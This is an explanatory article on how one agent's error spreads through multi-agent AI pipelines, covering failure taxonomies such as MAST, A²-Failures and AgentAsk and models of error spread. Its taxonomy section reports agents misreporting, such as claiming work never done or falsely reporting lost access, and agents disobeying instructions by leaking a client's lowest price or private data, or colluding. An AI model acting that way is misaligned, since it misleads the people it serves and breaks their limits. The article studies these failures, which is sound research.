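# How one faulty component spreads errors through multi-agent AI systems and tool pipelines

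## What is an error cascade in a system of AI agents?

An error cascade is the spread of one component's mistake to other components that rely on its output. In AI, the term usually applies to systems in which several language models share a task. For example, one model searches, another writes and a third checks, each using text the others produced. If an early model gets a number wrong, the result will be wrong even if the later models do their own parts well. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists such cascades among the risks of these systems. It gives the example of an invented inventory figure that leads later steps to order far too much stock, or too little.

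Language-processing software already had this problem in the 2000s, when it often ran as a series of separate programs. One labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on, the next worked out the grammar of the sentence, and another used the grammar to identify who did what to whom. Each program treated the previous one's single best guess as correct. *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors* (2006), by Jenny Finkel, Christopher Manning and Andrew Ng, described how mistakes spread and compounded as a result. They instead treated the whole series as a single probabilistic model and sampled from the possible outputs of every stage, so an interpretation that ranked second at an early stage could still be chosen at the end.

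### How one model's output becomes another's input

A language model produces text from the text it already has, which is called its context. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with instructions, memory and tools, so that it can act as well as answer. Tools are software that the model can call, such as a web search or a database. In a 2025 report from Australia's Gradient Institute, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues describe a common form of the loop as planning, acting and observing. The model writes a plan and a request for a tool, the surrounding program runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model, which plans again.

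Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write this loop down formally. An agent begins with a history that holds only the task. At step *t* the model takes in the history *h*(*t*) and selects an action *a*(*t*), the environment returns an observation *o*(*t*), and the program adds both to the end:

*h*(*t*+1) = *h*(*t*) ⊕ (*a*(*t*), *o*(*t*)), where ⊕ means joining the pieces end to end.

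If an agent searches a folder for "pandas" and the tool returns "Found 5 files", the request and reply stay in the history and affect every later step until the history exceeds the model's limit and the program truncates it. A wrong observation at step two can still be there at step twenty, in the same form as the correct ones. Labels that identify which tool or agent a passage came from don't show whether the passage is true.

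Teams of agents work the same way. An orchestrator is the agent or program that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. A subagent does one part and reports back. A handoff passes a result, a request or a responsibility from one component to the next, usually by means of a program that copies one model's output into another's context. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines agent *j* as having a link to agent *i* if *j*'s output goes into *i*'s context.

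How much text passes between agents depends on the design. In the experiments for *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), each agent received the original request and the outputs of all earlier agents, so the third agent could still compare the second answer with the first. In the plain sequential set-up that IMDA describes, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. Splitting up work has benefits: each agent can specialise, several can work at once, and a designer can give each one only the permissions it needs. But as Kim and colleagues point out, a single agent keeps its whole history in one place, whereas a team has to compress it into messages, which loses some of it.

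### Four ways to connect agents

The pattern of who receives whose output is the system's topology. Names vary from paper to paper, but four basic arrangements recur.

In a chain, each stage works from the output of the stage before. For example, one agent translates a contract, the next summarises the translation and a third drafts a reply from the summary.

In a star, everything goes through the orchestrator at the hub, and the subagents generally see only their own part of the task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a research system like this in 2025. As the programmer Simon Willison described it that June, a lead agent splits the user's question into subtasks and gives them to subagents, each with a separate context. The lead agent also saves its plan to a memory, because the system truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process)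 and the plan could be lost.

In a mesh, agents message each other directly. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, contrasts subagents, which return results to the agent that called them, with members of an "agent team," which message each other and coordinate through a shared task list. The distinction is not strict, since some subagents can also message each other.

Independent workers do not communicate. Each produces its own output, and a program joins the outputs. In the version Kim and colleagues tested, the program placed the answers one after another without comparing them or taking a vote. For example, a firm might have ten agents each summarise one competitor, then paste the ten summaries into one file. A mistake in one summary cannot mislead the other nine agents, but nothing stops it from reaching the reader.

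### A wrong figure in a company report

As a hypothetical example, a five-stage pipeline produces a short company report for an investor. The search stage finds the company's annual accounts, a press release and an estimate of its market size. The extraction stage pulls out the key figures. The calculation stage works out growth and ratios, the writing stage turns these into prose, and the review stage checks the draft.

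The main table in the accounts is labelled "in thousands of euros". It lists revenue as 48,200, meaning €48.2 million, up from 43,000 the year before. The extraction stage misreads thousands as millions and passes on revenue of €48.2 billion, up from €43 billion.

The calculation stage first computes growth and gets 12%, which is correct because the same mistake is in both years' figures and cancels out. Then it divides revenue by the size of the market, €120 billion, and gets a share of 40%. The arithmetic is correct, but the true share is 0.04% because the revenue figure is wrong. The writing stage describes "a dominant supplier with double-digit growth". The review stage compares the draft with the calculations, finds that every number matches, and approves it. The investor's final page therefore describes a company with 310 employees as a dominant supplier.

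The phrase "dominant supplier" contains no figure that anyone could look up, yet it depends entirely on the wrong one. Xie and colleagues distinguish between repeating a false claim and adopting it. An agent adopts a claim if its output entails the claim, or if its conclusion or action would no longer hold without it. A reviewer that writes "the €48.2 billion looks wrong" has repeated the figure but not adopted it. The writing stage adopted the figure when it wrote "dominant supplier", but a text search for "48.2 billion" would miss that phrase, which is the most misleading one in the report.

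The pipeline had several chances to stop this error. The extraction stage could have passed on the line above the table with the number, so that later stages could check the unit. A simple rule before the calculation stage could have divided revenue by headcount. €48.2 billion among 310 people is about €155 million each, which should halt any pipeline. The press release, already among the search results, gave sales of "about €48 million", so comparing the two documents would have exposed the conflict. The error was much harder to catch by the writing stage, which received only the calculated figures. The reviewer had the draft and the calculations but not the accounts. A more capable model in that role might have flagged the figures, but it could not have confirmed that they were wrong.

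Errors do more damage when agents can act as well as write. Reid and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical error in a manufacturer's supply chain. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". A procurement agent then places rush orders for material to make 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory's schedule and books overtime, and a logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouse space. When the planning agent starts, the forecast and the confirmation that materials are coming seem to corroborate each other, but both depend on the same misread chart. Unlike an investor who can throw away a bad report, the manufacturer has by now committed millions.

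### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of computer systems that people can justifiably rely on, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech treats as near-synonyms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004, defines all three. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, a definition that reflects how much identifying the cause can depend on judgement. Faults can also lie dormant until some input activates them.

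In the company report, the fault is whatever makes the extraction stage overlook units, perhaps an instruction that doesn't mention them. The fault did no harm as long as accounts arrived in plain euros. The table in thousands activated it and produced an error, the figure of €48.2 billion in the stage's working state. The stage failed when it passed that figure on, and the system as a whole failed only when the report reached the investor.

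Avižienis and colleagues also describe how an error passes from one component to the next. When an error in component A reaches the service A provides to component B, A's failure acts on B as an external fault and carries the error into B. An error cascade is a repetition of this step. An external fault can cause an error in B only if B already has a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the external one do harm. The calculation stage had one, since it accepted any revenue figure. So even when a single component starts a cascade, the components that carry it further have a weakness too. In the paper's terms, the less B does to guard against A's failures, the more it trusts A, even if nobody decided that it should.

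Many errors do not spread. Later stages may never need the wrong value, something may overwrite it, or redundant information may make up for it. If the investor had asked only about growth, the misread unit would have done no harm.

Amplification means that an error affects more of the system as work proceeds, and damping means that it affects less. Researchers measure this in ways that aren't directly comparable. Jamshidi and colleagues score how much of each agent's answer lacks factual support, then divide the last agent's score by the first agent's. A result above one means amplification, and below one means damping. Xie and colleagues follow a single false claim and estimate what share of the agents has adopted it. One of Kim and colleagues' measures divides a team's error rate by that of a single agent, which doesn't show where any particular error went. A chain could score well on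 one measure and badly on another, for instance if it removed most of the false sentences from a draft but every agent adopted the one that remained. The length of the chain also matters, because small error rates compound over many stages.

In most writing about agents, a silent failure is one that raises no signal when it occurs, so work continues as if nothing were wrong. The term can have a different meaning in older engineering texts. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of failure an "unsignaled failure" and use "silent failure" only when a component delivers nothing at all.

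### Why nothing crashes

Conventional software has many ways to detect damaged or missing messages. Network protocols attach checksums, short codes that stop matching if the content changes, and use timers to detect when a message hasn't arrived and should be sent again. A program that needs a number and receives a blank will often halt, which interrupts the work but shows that something went wrong.

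Plain language offers much less of this protection. A message between agents can lose part of its content or go out of date and still be readable, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Messages Go Wrong*. In their opening illustration, some of the evidence meant for a verifying agent is lost on the way, but the remaining message is still valid, so the verifier accepts it and the work continues. They also injected communication faults into running teams of agents. Among 8,335 failed runs with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of failure. The share was 76.2% for faults that removed part of a message's content.

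Those experiments damaged messages in transit between agents. The misread revenue figure, by contrast, arrived exactly as the extraction stage sent it, so it would have passed every transmission check. Even a typed contract, a machine-checkable statement of what a handoff must contain, would have helped little if the extraction stage had filled in the unit as "millions".

Language models also tend to fill gaps. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may invent details missing from an ambiguous message, and that agents typically build on a dubious result that a human colleague might have questioned. Ordinary programs also build on bad results, as when a spreadsheet multiplies a wrong number as readily as a right one. But a language model can sometimes flag that 310 people are unlikely to bring in €48 billion, without anyone having written a rule for it. Jamshidi and colleagues therefore allow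 that later agents may preserve, soften, correct, amplify or replace an early false claim. A score for the final answer alone cannot show which of these happened.

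## What kinds of failure have been catalogued, and how common are they?

Researchers look for failures by reading traces, which record every message, tool call and tool result of a run in order. Several groups have catalogued the failures they found. Many later studies reuse a catalogue from the University of California, Berkeley, called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy).

### MAST and its 14 failure modes

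Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, did not start from a list of expected failures. Experts read 150 traces, noted whatever went wrong and grouped the notes into recurring types, or modes. Annotators then labelled traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They reached an agreement of 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for lucky matches:

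κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If chance gave 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 would mean they agreed on 94% of labels.

Reading traces by hand is slow, so the team had OpenAI's o1 model label a larger set, MAST-Data. It holds 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, the software packages with which developers build agent teams. The kappa between o1 and the human experts was 0.77. The published percentages therefore rest mostly on a model's judgement and are noisier than the 0.88 suggests. These are the figures from the third version of the paper:

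| Category | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | An agent breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | Agents redo finished work | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent context and falls back to an earlier state | 2.8% |
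| | Unawareness of termination conditions | Agents don't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without reason | 2.2% |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear information | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | Work drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something it has | 0.85% |
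| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what it received | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | Work ends before the task is done | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Agents skip a check or do part of it | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check passes a wrong result | 9.1% |

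"Misalignment" here means that agents work at cross-purposes. It has nothing to do with whether an AI system's goals match those of its developers.

One trace from the paper shows information withholding. An agent handling a phone account knew that the login name had to be a phone number but didn't tell the supervising agent, and the logins kept failing. In another trace, which shows a verification failure, a team wrote a chess program and approved it after superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, without testing it against the rules of chess.

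Each percentage is a share of all labels, not of runs, because the percentages add up to 100% and one run can carry several labels. Few of the labels concern what passes between agents. Withholding information, ignoring input and failing to ask for clarification together make up just under 10%. The four most common failure modes, which account for 53%, can all occur in an agent working alone.

### How often the systems failed

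Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7% across the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied. The systems were tested on different benchmarks, so these rates can't be used to rank them, and much of the spread may come from differences in task difficulty.

The researchers also tried to repair one system, ChatDev, which imitates a software company by giving agents roles such as chief executive and programmer. Junior agents had sometimes ended a discussion before it had covered all the requirements. The researchers rewrote the roles so that only the senior agent could close a conversation, and they told reviewers to look for task-specific problems. With these changes and the same underlying model, success on a set of programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. A second change let work return for review until the chief technology officer agent approved it, and success reached 40.6%.

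So some of the failures came from how the team was organised, not only from the model. But the evidence is thin, because the first gain may be only three programs. The three percentages match 8, 11 and 13 successes in 32 tasks. Most of the programs still failed after the larger change.

The figures are also old. MAST-Data comes from systems running on GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, all several generations behind the models of late 2026. In a later study, researchers at IBM and UC Berkeley used MAST to label 310 traces of agents handling IT incidents. Runs with Google's Gemini-3-Flash averaged 2.6 failure modes each, compared with 5.3 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. MAST's categories still applied, but the number of failure modes per run depended heavily on the model, which is a good reason not to apply the 2025 percentages to a current system.

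Percentages also differ between versions of the MAST paper. An earlier version put the three categories at 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, and called the first one "specification issues". Both sets of numbers are still cited, sometimes without saying which version they come from. For this reason, *Maat* (2026), a paper about checking agents' work with fixed rules, leaves out the frequencies of individual modes.

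Users of MAST also don't all mean the same thing by its labels. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it to classify failures in forecasting teams. In one team, later stages settled on a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance, which fits MAST's verification category well. Another case fitted no single mode. The paper assigned it to mode 2.4, which it describes as agents falling out of sync about a shared target, but MAST defines 2.4 as information withholding. The kappa of 0.88 measures how well one trained group agreed, and other groups may agree less.

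### When agents work for different owners

The systems in MAST-Data each have one owner, and their agents share a workspace. But agents increasingly deal with agents that belong to someone else, as when a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, mostly from Salesforce, catalogued failures in this situation in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (October 2026). Their catalogue, A²-Failures, draws on more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios.

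Each agent ran in its own sealed container, with private documents, tools and passwords, and could reach the others only by message. Each acted for a principal, the person or organisation whose interests it was supposed to serve. In the 224 legal scenarios, a lead agent had to write a document while other agents held some of the sources. Other scenarios involved customer records, security incidents, auctions and contract negotiations. The models were much newer than those in MAST-Data and included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6.

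The catalogue has 20 modes in four categories:

- Discovery and delegation has five modes. An agent may never contact a colleague that holds what it needs, or may drop a price ceiling when it hands on a task.
- Grounding and consistency also has five. An agent may file its work before a reply arrives, or two parties may file records that disagree.
- Verification has four. An agent may accept a claim unchecked, or notice a contradiction and carry on regardless.
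- Conduct and fidelity has six, including claims to have done work that never happened, leaks of private data, and collusion.

The first main finding is that agents contacted each other when the wording of the task prompted them to, but often didn't otherwise. Giving them a directory of colleagues made little difference. In 46 runs, lead agents built on OpenAI's Codex sent no messages and never mentioned the agents in the directory. One of these leads wrote an antitrust memo that listed an expert's report and a sales file as "not provided", although two colleagues had them and the lead had asked neither.

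The second finding, which bears most directly on cascades, is that no agent in any trace fetched or queried a source again to check another agent's factual claim. In one run, only one member of the team could reach the web. After its built-in browsing tool failed twice, it told the others that it had no access, although a simple command-line request might have worked. The team accepted this and never found the answer. In another run, an agent in the same position tried the command line and got the answer at once. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable member, unless checking is built into the protocol.

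The transcripts do contain some disagreement, which qualifies that conclusion. In a simulated security incident, an analyst agent cited its own records and told the lead agent that the lead had isolated the wrong machine. The lead refused to change course. The analyst then named the right machine in its written account but entered the wrong one in the field that counted. Agents also sometimes repeated a calculation, but the researchers saw none go back to the outside source behind another agent's claim. They used other agents to tag the traces and checked the most important tags by hand, so they could have missed an exception.

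Scoring the finished work missed many of these failures. The antitrust memo with documents falsely reported as missing still scored 0.75 out of 1. In a lease negotiation, the seller's agent revealed its client's lowest acceptable price, which its instructions expressly prohibited, but the final agreement passed every check.

A²-Failures doesn't give a percentage for each failure mode. Shekkizhar and colleagues say their results show which failures occur but not how often, partly because they ran each model in the software built for it and could not fully separate the model's effects from the software's.

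### Errors in the message itself

MAST labels whole runs. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAsk*, labelled each message that one agent sent to another, in 824 execution logs. Several annotators did the work, with a kappa of 0.84. They used four categories:

- A data gap is a missing detail that the recipient needs, such as a unit, a condition or an exception.
- Referential drift occurs when a name stops meaning the same thing to both sides. For example, "the client" might be the buyer in one message and the seller in the next.
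- Signal corruption is a wrong fact, a unit mistake or a malformed structure that later agents reuse as if it were correct.
- A capability gap arises when a job goes to an agent that is poorly suited to it, such as algebra to an agent tuned for explanation.

Signal corruption made up 36.8% of the handoff errors, data gaps 29.1%, referential drift 27.3% and capability gaps 6.8%. The most common type evidently depends on the task. In the team's later experiments on mathematics, general-knowledge and programming benchmarks, data gaps led with 36.8%, followed by signal corruption with 30.9%, referential drift with 20.7% and capability gaps with 11.6%.

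In those experiments, a small model watched each handoff and could ask one of the agents a question. The model judged one question sufficient for 82.5% of data gaps but only 49.5% of capability gaps. The difference makes sense, since an agent can supply a missing unit when asked but can't acquire a missing skill.

Lin and colleagues conclude that most failures in agent teams arise at the handoff. Their method can't quite establish this, because the annotators labeled only messages and so could find errors only there. The four shares add up to 100%, so failures that never reached a message aren't counted. It is also unclear how many errors the percentages describe, because the paper's sample size, 824, is the number of logs, and one log can contain many messages.

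### What the three catalogues count

| | MAST | A²-Failures | AgentAsk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 1,642 traces from seven frameworks | More than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios | 824 logs |
| Setting | One owner, shared workspace | Separate owners, private data | Handoffs within a team |
| What annotators judge | A whole run | Each agent's conduct, measured against its owner's interests | A single message |
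| Number of types | 14 | 20 | 4 |
| Frequencies | Shares of all labels | None | Shares of handoff errors |

The measured rate of missing information depends on how a taxonomy defines and counts failures. In MAST, information withholding is the rarest mode, at 0.85% of labels, while in AgentAsk, data gaps account for 29.1%. Neither figure is a general rate of lost information. Part of the difference arises because AgentAsk has fewer categories and excludes everything outside the handoff. The definitions also differ, since MAST's mode applies only when an agent has the information and withholds it, whereas a data gap requires only an incomplete message. If the recipient carries on without asking, a MAST annotator may instead record a failure to ask for clarification, which attributes the omission to the recipient.

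Shekkizhar and colleagues compared their 20 modes with MAST's. Five occur in much the same form in both settings, and six take a sharper form when agents have separate owners. Two change their meaning. For instance, withholding information is a failure inside a team but may be what a negotiator's client wants. Seven have no MAST equivalent, including the false "not provided". Three MAST modes (step repetition, lost history and conversation resets) have no counterpart in A²-Failures because they require a shared process. These three account for about a fifth of MAST's labels.

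Other researchers have built catalogues from different material. Zhou and colleagues used faults they injected into messages, while others used group discussions between agents or problems that developers reported in open-source projects.

Each scheme gives a different label to the error in the company report, where revenue of €48.2 million was misread as €48.2 billion. AgentAsk fits best, because the extraction stage sent a unit mistake that later stages reused, which matches AgentAsk's definition of signal corruption almost word for word. If the extraction stage had sent "48,200" without a unit and the calculation stage had assumed millions, the page would have been wrong in the same way, but the cause would have been a data gap.

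MAST has no failure mode for misreading a table. If the instructions told the extraction stage to check units, an annotator could record a breach of the task specification. Otherwise, the clearest label applies to the review stage, even though the mistake was made during extraction. The reviewer compared the draft with the calculations but not with the accounts, which is incomplete verification, although an annotator might reasonably choose incorrect verification because the reviewer approved a wrong report.

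A²-Failures properly applies only if another organisation's agent, such as a data supplier's, did the extraction. In that case, the calculation stage treated the supplier's report of the accounts as the accounts themselves, which is "filing on unchecked corroboration". Any stage that had both the revenue and the headcount of 310 could also be labelled "undrawn conclusion", which describes an agent whose own records contain contradictory facts that it never connects.

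### Which failure came first?

In all three catalogues, a label shows that a type of failure appears in a run, but not whether it came first or caused the others. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), which applies MAST to teams that adapt their own structure, notes that each mode has a typical stage, before, during or after the main work, and that some span several stages and propagate. But a mode's typical stage doesn't establish the order of events in a particular run. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that an error can also obscure its origin as it spreads.

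Some failure modes may have little effect on whether a run succeeds, since Cemri and colleagues found MAST's failure modes in successful runs too. In their account of the work on IT incidents, Cemri, Pan and Stoica therefore separate fatal modes, such as failing to detect when to stop, from benign ones, which can occur in runs that still succeed.

That study found incorrect verification to be the strongest predictor of failure across all three models it tested. But a run that ends with a wrong answer and a declaration of success has, almost by definition, verified incorrectly, whatever produced the answer, so this finding doesn't show that better checking would prevent most failures. The study also describes the runs with 5.3 modes as cascades in which one early mistake led to the rest. That may be right, but the count alone isn't enough to establish it, since five unrelated faults would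 give the same number.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) claims more than its numbers support. It presents an incident-investigation system in which ordinary code, instead of the language model, tracks the work, decides when to stop and runs the checks. According to the paper, this eliminates the system-design and verification failures that make up over two-thirds of those observed. But the shares it cites, 44.2% and 23.5%, match those of MAST-Data, which come from other systems doing other tasks. Also, a run labelled with failures from two categories may still fail after a designer removes the cause of one.

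Separating causes from consequences requires changing one thing and running the system again. Suppose an engineer corrects the revenue in the company report to €48.2 million and restarts the pipeline from the calculation stage. The market share comes out at 0.04%, "dominant supplier" disappears, and the report is correct. The later errors were therefore consequences of the misread unit. But the review stage still compares the draft only with the calculations, so an annotator could give it the same label for incomplete verification even though the run succeeded.

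## When does one error grow, and when does it die out?

The simplest estimate treats a pipeline as a row of stages that must all get their part right. If each of *N* stages is right with probability *p*, then

P(every stage is right) = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ᴺ

The company report described earlier comes from a five-stage pipeline. If each stage is right 95% of the time, the whole report is right 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. With twenty such stages, that falls to 36%. More reliable stages postpone this decline but don't prevent it. At 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026).

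The same reasoning applies to time instead of stages. In an example from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an agent has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work. If its failure rate stays constant, it has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's work. The paper treats the constant rate as a baseline for measuring deviations, not as a law.

### Why real chains do better or worse than the formula

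The serial formula assumes that every stage matters to the result, that no later stage repairs an earlier error, and that errors are independent, meaning a stage's chance of error doesn't depend on what happened at the others.

Repair makes a large difference in a long chain. If each of twenty stages is right 95% of the time, the whole chain is right 36% of the time. If later stages fix half of all errors, each stage is in effect right 97.5% of the time, and the whole chain is right 60% of the time.

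A chain can be more or less reliable than it would be if its stages made errors independently. Suppose that every stage makes an error on 5% of documents. If all stages fail on the same 5%, perhaps the badly scanned ones, a chain of twenty stages gets everything right on 95% of documents. If each stage fails on a different 5%, a chain of five gets everything right on 75% of documents, and a chain of twenty on none. Each stage is equally reliable in both cases, so testing stages one at a time can't show how often the whole chain will work.

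*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten language models on tasks of four lengths and found success rates both below and above what independent errors would predict. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. The long tasks were about four times as long, so independent errors would predict 0.758⁴ = 33.0%, but it completed only 22.2%. The paper suggests that agents persist in a wrong hypothesis or tool call instead of recovering. That can't be the whole explanation, because the calculation already counts a single unrepaired error as a failure. Persistence lowers success further only if some errors are harmless in a short task but do damage later in a long one. The long tasks may also have been harder step for step. Across all ten models, success averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, where the same calculation predicts about 34%.

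The assumption that errors go unrepaired is often nearly true for an agent working alone. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that agents in three domains seldom recovered from a first mistake and rarely noticed it. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cautions that errors in such data don't occur at random, and that a hard task may cause both the first mistake and the failure to recover.

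The serial formula gives the chance that nothing goes wrong. It doesn't describe what happens to an error after it occurs, and it doesn't cover teams whose agents send messages back and forth.

### A model of how one claim spreads

Xie and colleagues model how a single false claim spreads through a team of agents, using mathematics similar to that used for epidemics. They write *s*ᵢ(*t*) for the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim at round *t*. The claim's coverage, *S*(*t*), is the average of these probabilities over all agents.

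Two rates control the spread. The transmission rate β is the probability that an agent that has adopted the claim causes a given recipient to adopt it in one round. The recovery rate δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim in one round, whether by forgetting it, correcting itself or checking it. The next round's probability then follows in four steps:

1. An agent that has adopted the claim keeps it with probability 1 − δ. This contributes (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*).
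2. A sender *j* has adopted the claim with probability *s*ⱼ(*t*) and then transmits it with probability β. The probability that *j* does not cause adoption is therefore 1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*).
3. If the senders act independently, the probability that none of them causes adoption is the product of these terms, ∏(1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*)), taken over every agent whose output *i* receives. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 minus that product.
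4. Only an agent that hasn't adopted the claim can newly adopt it, so the result of step 3 is multiplied by 1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*).

Adding the two contributions gives

*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*))]

If β is 0.37, a recipient has a 37% chance of adopting a claim from one sender that has certainly adopted it. With four such senders, the chance rises to 1 − 0.63⁴ = 84%. This calculation treats the four messages as independent, which is doubtful if they all repeat the same sentence.

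### The threshold for early growth

When the claim is new, every *s* is close to zero, and the equation becomes much simpler. The factor 1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*) is almost 1, and the bracket is almost equal to β times the sum of the senders' probabilities. With four senders at 1% each and β at 0.37, for example, the exact value is 1.47% and the sum gives 1.48%. For the whole team at once, this becomes

**s**(*t*+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)*I* + β*A*] **s**(*t*)

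Here **s** is the list of all the agents' probabilities. *A* is a table with a 1 wherever one agent receives another's output and a 0 elsewhere, and *I* is the identity matrix, which carries over each agent's own value.

How fast the list grows depends on the spectral radius of *A*, written ρ(*A*). If every agent starts with the number 1, and in each round its number becomes the sum of the numbers held by the agents it receives output from, then ρ(*A*) is the factor by which the numbers grow per round in the long run. If five agents all receive one another's output, each number goes from 1 to 4 to 16, so the radius is 4. In a star with a hub and four workers, linked in both directions, the numbers quadruple every two rounds, so the radius is 2.

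The claim's probability therefore grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(*A*) per round. That factor is above 1 exactly when

βρ(*A*) > δ

In words, an error grows at first if the links spread it faster than the agents drop it.

For five fully connected agents, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025, which gives a growth factor of 1 − 0.025 + 0.37 × 4, or about 2.46. Growth slows as fewer agents are left to convince. Starting with every agent at 20%, the full equation gives coverage of 41% after one round, then 68%, 88% and 95%. If the agents were more sceptical (β = 0.05) and dropped the claim more readily (δ = 0.3), the growth factor would be 0.7 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.9. Coverage would then fall from 20% to 17% after one round, 15% after two and below 7% after ten.

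### Why the threshold misses chains

In a one-way chain, the first agent receives nothing from the others, so in the exercise with numbers, its number drops to 0 after one round. The second agent's number drops to 0 a round later, and a chain of five is all zeros after five rounds. The chain's spectral radius, ρ(*A*), is 0, so βρ(*A*) is also 0, and the condition predicts that every error dies out, however credulous the agents are.

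The chain that Xie and colleagues tested was strictly one-way, with five agents and links only from each agent to the next. Coverage still reached 92%:

| Topology | Spectral radius | β | δ | Growth factor | Coverage after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 2.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 92% |
| Mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 2.46 | 98.2% |

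The threshold describes what would happen if the rounds went on indefinitely. In a chain, no other agent can pass the claim back to the first agent once that agent has dropped it, so the claim must eventually disappear, starting at the front. But with δ at 0.005, an agent keeps the claim for 200 rounds on average, and the experiment lasted five. In those five rounds, the claim had a high chance of crossing each link and spread to one more agent per round. A test for multiplication can't detect this additive growth. Even if the error would have died out by round 500, readers of a finished report would still see it.

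A better method for pipelines is to add up the routes by which an error can reach the end. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, treat each call to an agent as a separate point in a graph. If a writer sends a draft to a reviewer and then revises it, the writer appears twice. Even a team with feedback loops then becomes a one-way graph, because no message travels back in time. If *W* records how strongly an error at one point affects the next, the total effect is

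*I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ

where *L* is the number of links in the longest route. The sum ends there, so it needs no assumption about what happens in the long run.

Yu and colleagues tested this with three Qwen models in six kinds of team. They measured how an error changed each agent's input and output, combined the measurements along the routes, and predicted how much the final answer would change. Their predictions ranked the test conditions well, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a formula fitted directly from the initial error to the final answer. Their predictions of the size of the change were only slightly better than the formula's, with an average error of about 0.23 compared with 0.25.

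### How far to trust the fitted rates

The values of β and δ in the table describe how reliably agents copied a random, meaningless codeword, not how readily they believe a false claim. Xie and colleagues estimated these values from 20 trials per topology, counting an agent as affected if its output contained the exact codeword. They started the fitted equation with every agent at the same average level, although the codeword began at a particular place. A good fit therefore shows that the equation can match the overall curve, not that it correctly predicts the order in which agents adopted the codeword.

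β is not a fixed property of an agent either. It was 0.92 in the chain and 0.37 in the mesh, so a value measured in one team could be badly wrong for another. The paper calls the threshold a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

Even where the threshold applies, crossing it makes an error more likely to spread but doesn't guarantee that it will. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, derive a similar condition that explicitly includes correction. In its simplest form, it multiplies the share of agents that haven't already been warned, the probability that an agent adopts the claim on receiving it, and the number of times one adopter exposes others before someone corrects it. If the product is above 1, each adopter produces more than one new adopter on average, and the error takes hold.

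They then simulated networks of 32 agents, with 500 runs per setting, and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents adopted the error. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs when the product was 0.64. At 1.20, they occurred in 19.6%, so most errors still died out by chance. At 2.4, they occurred in 58.4%.

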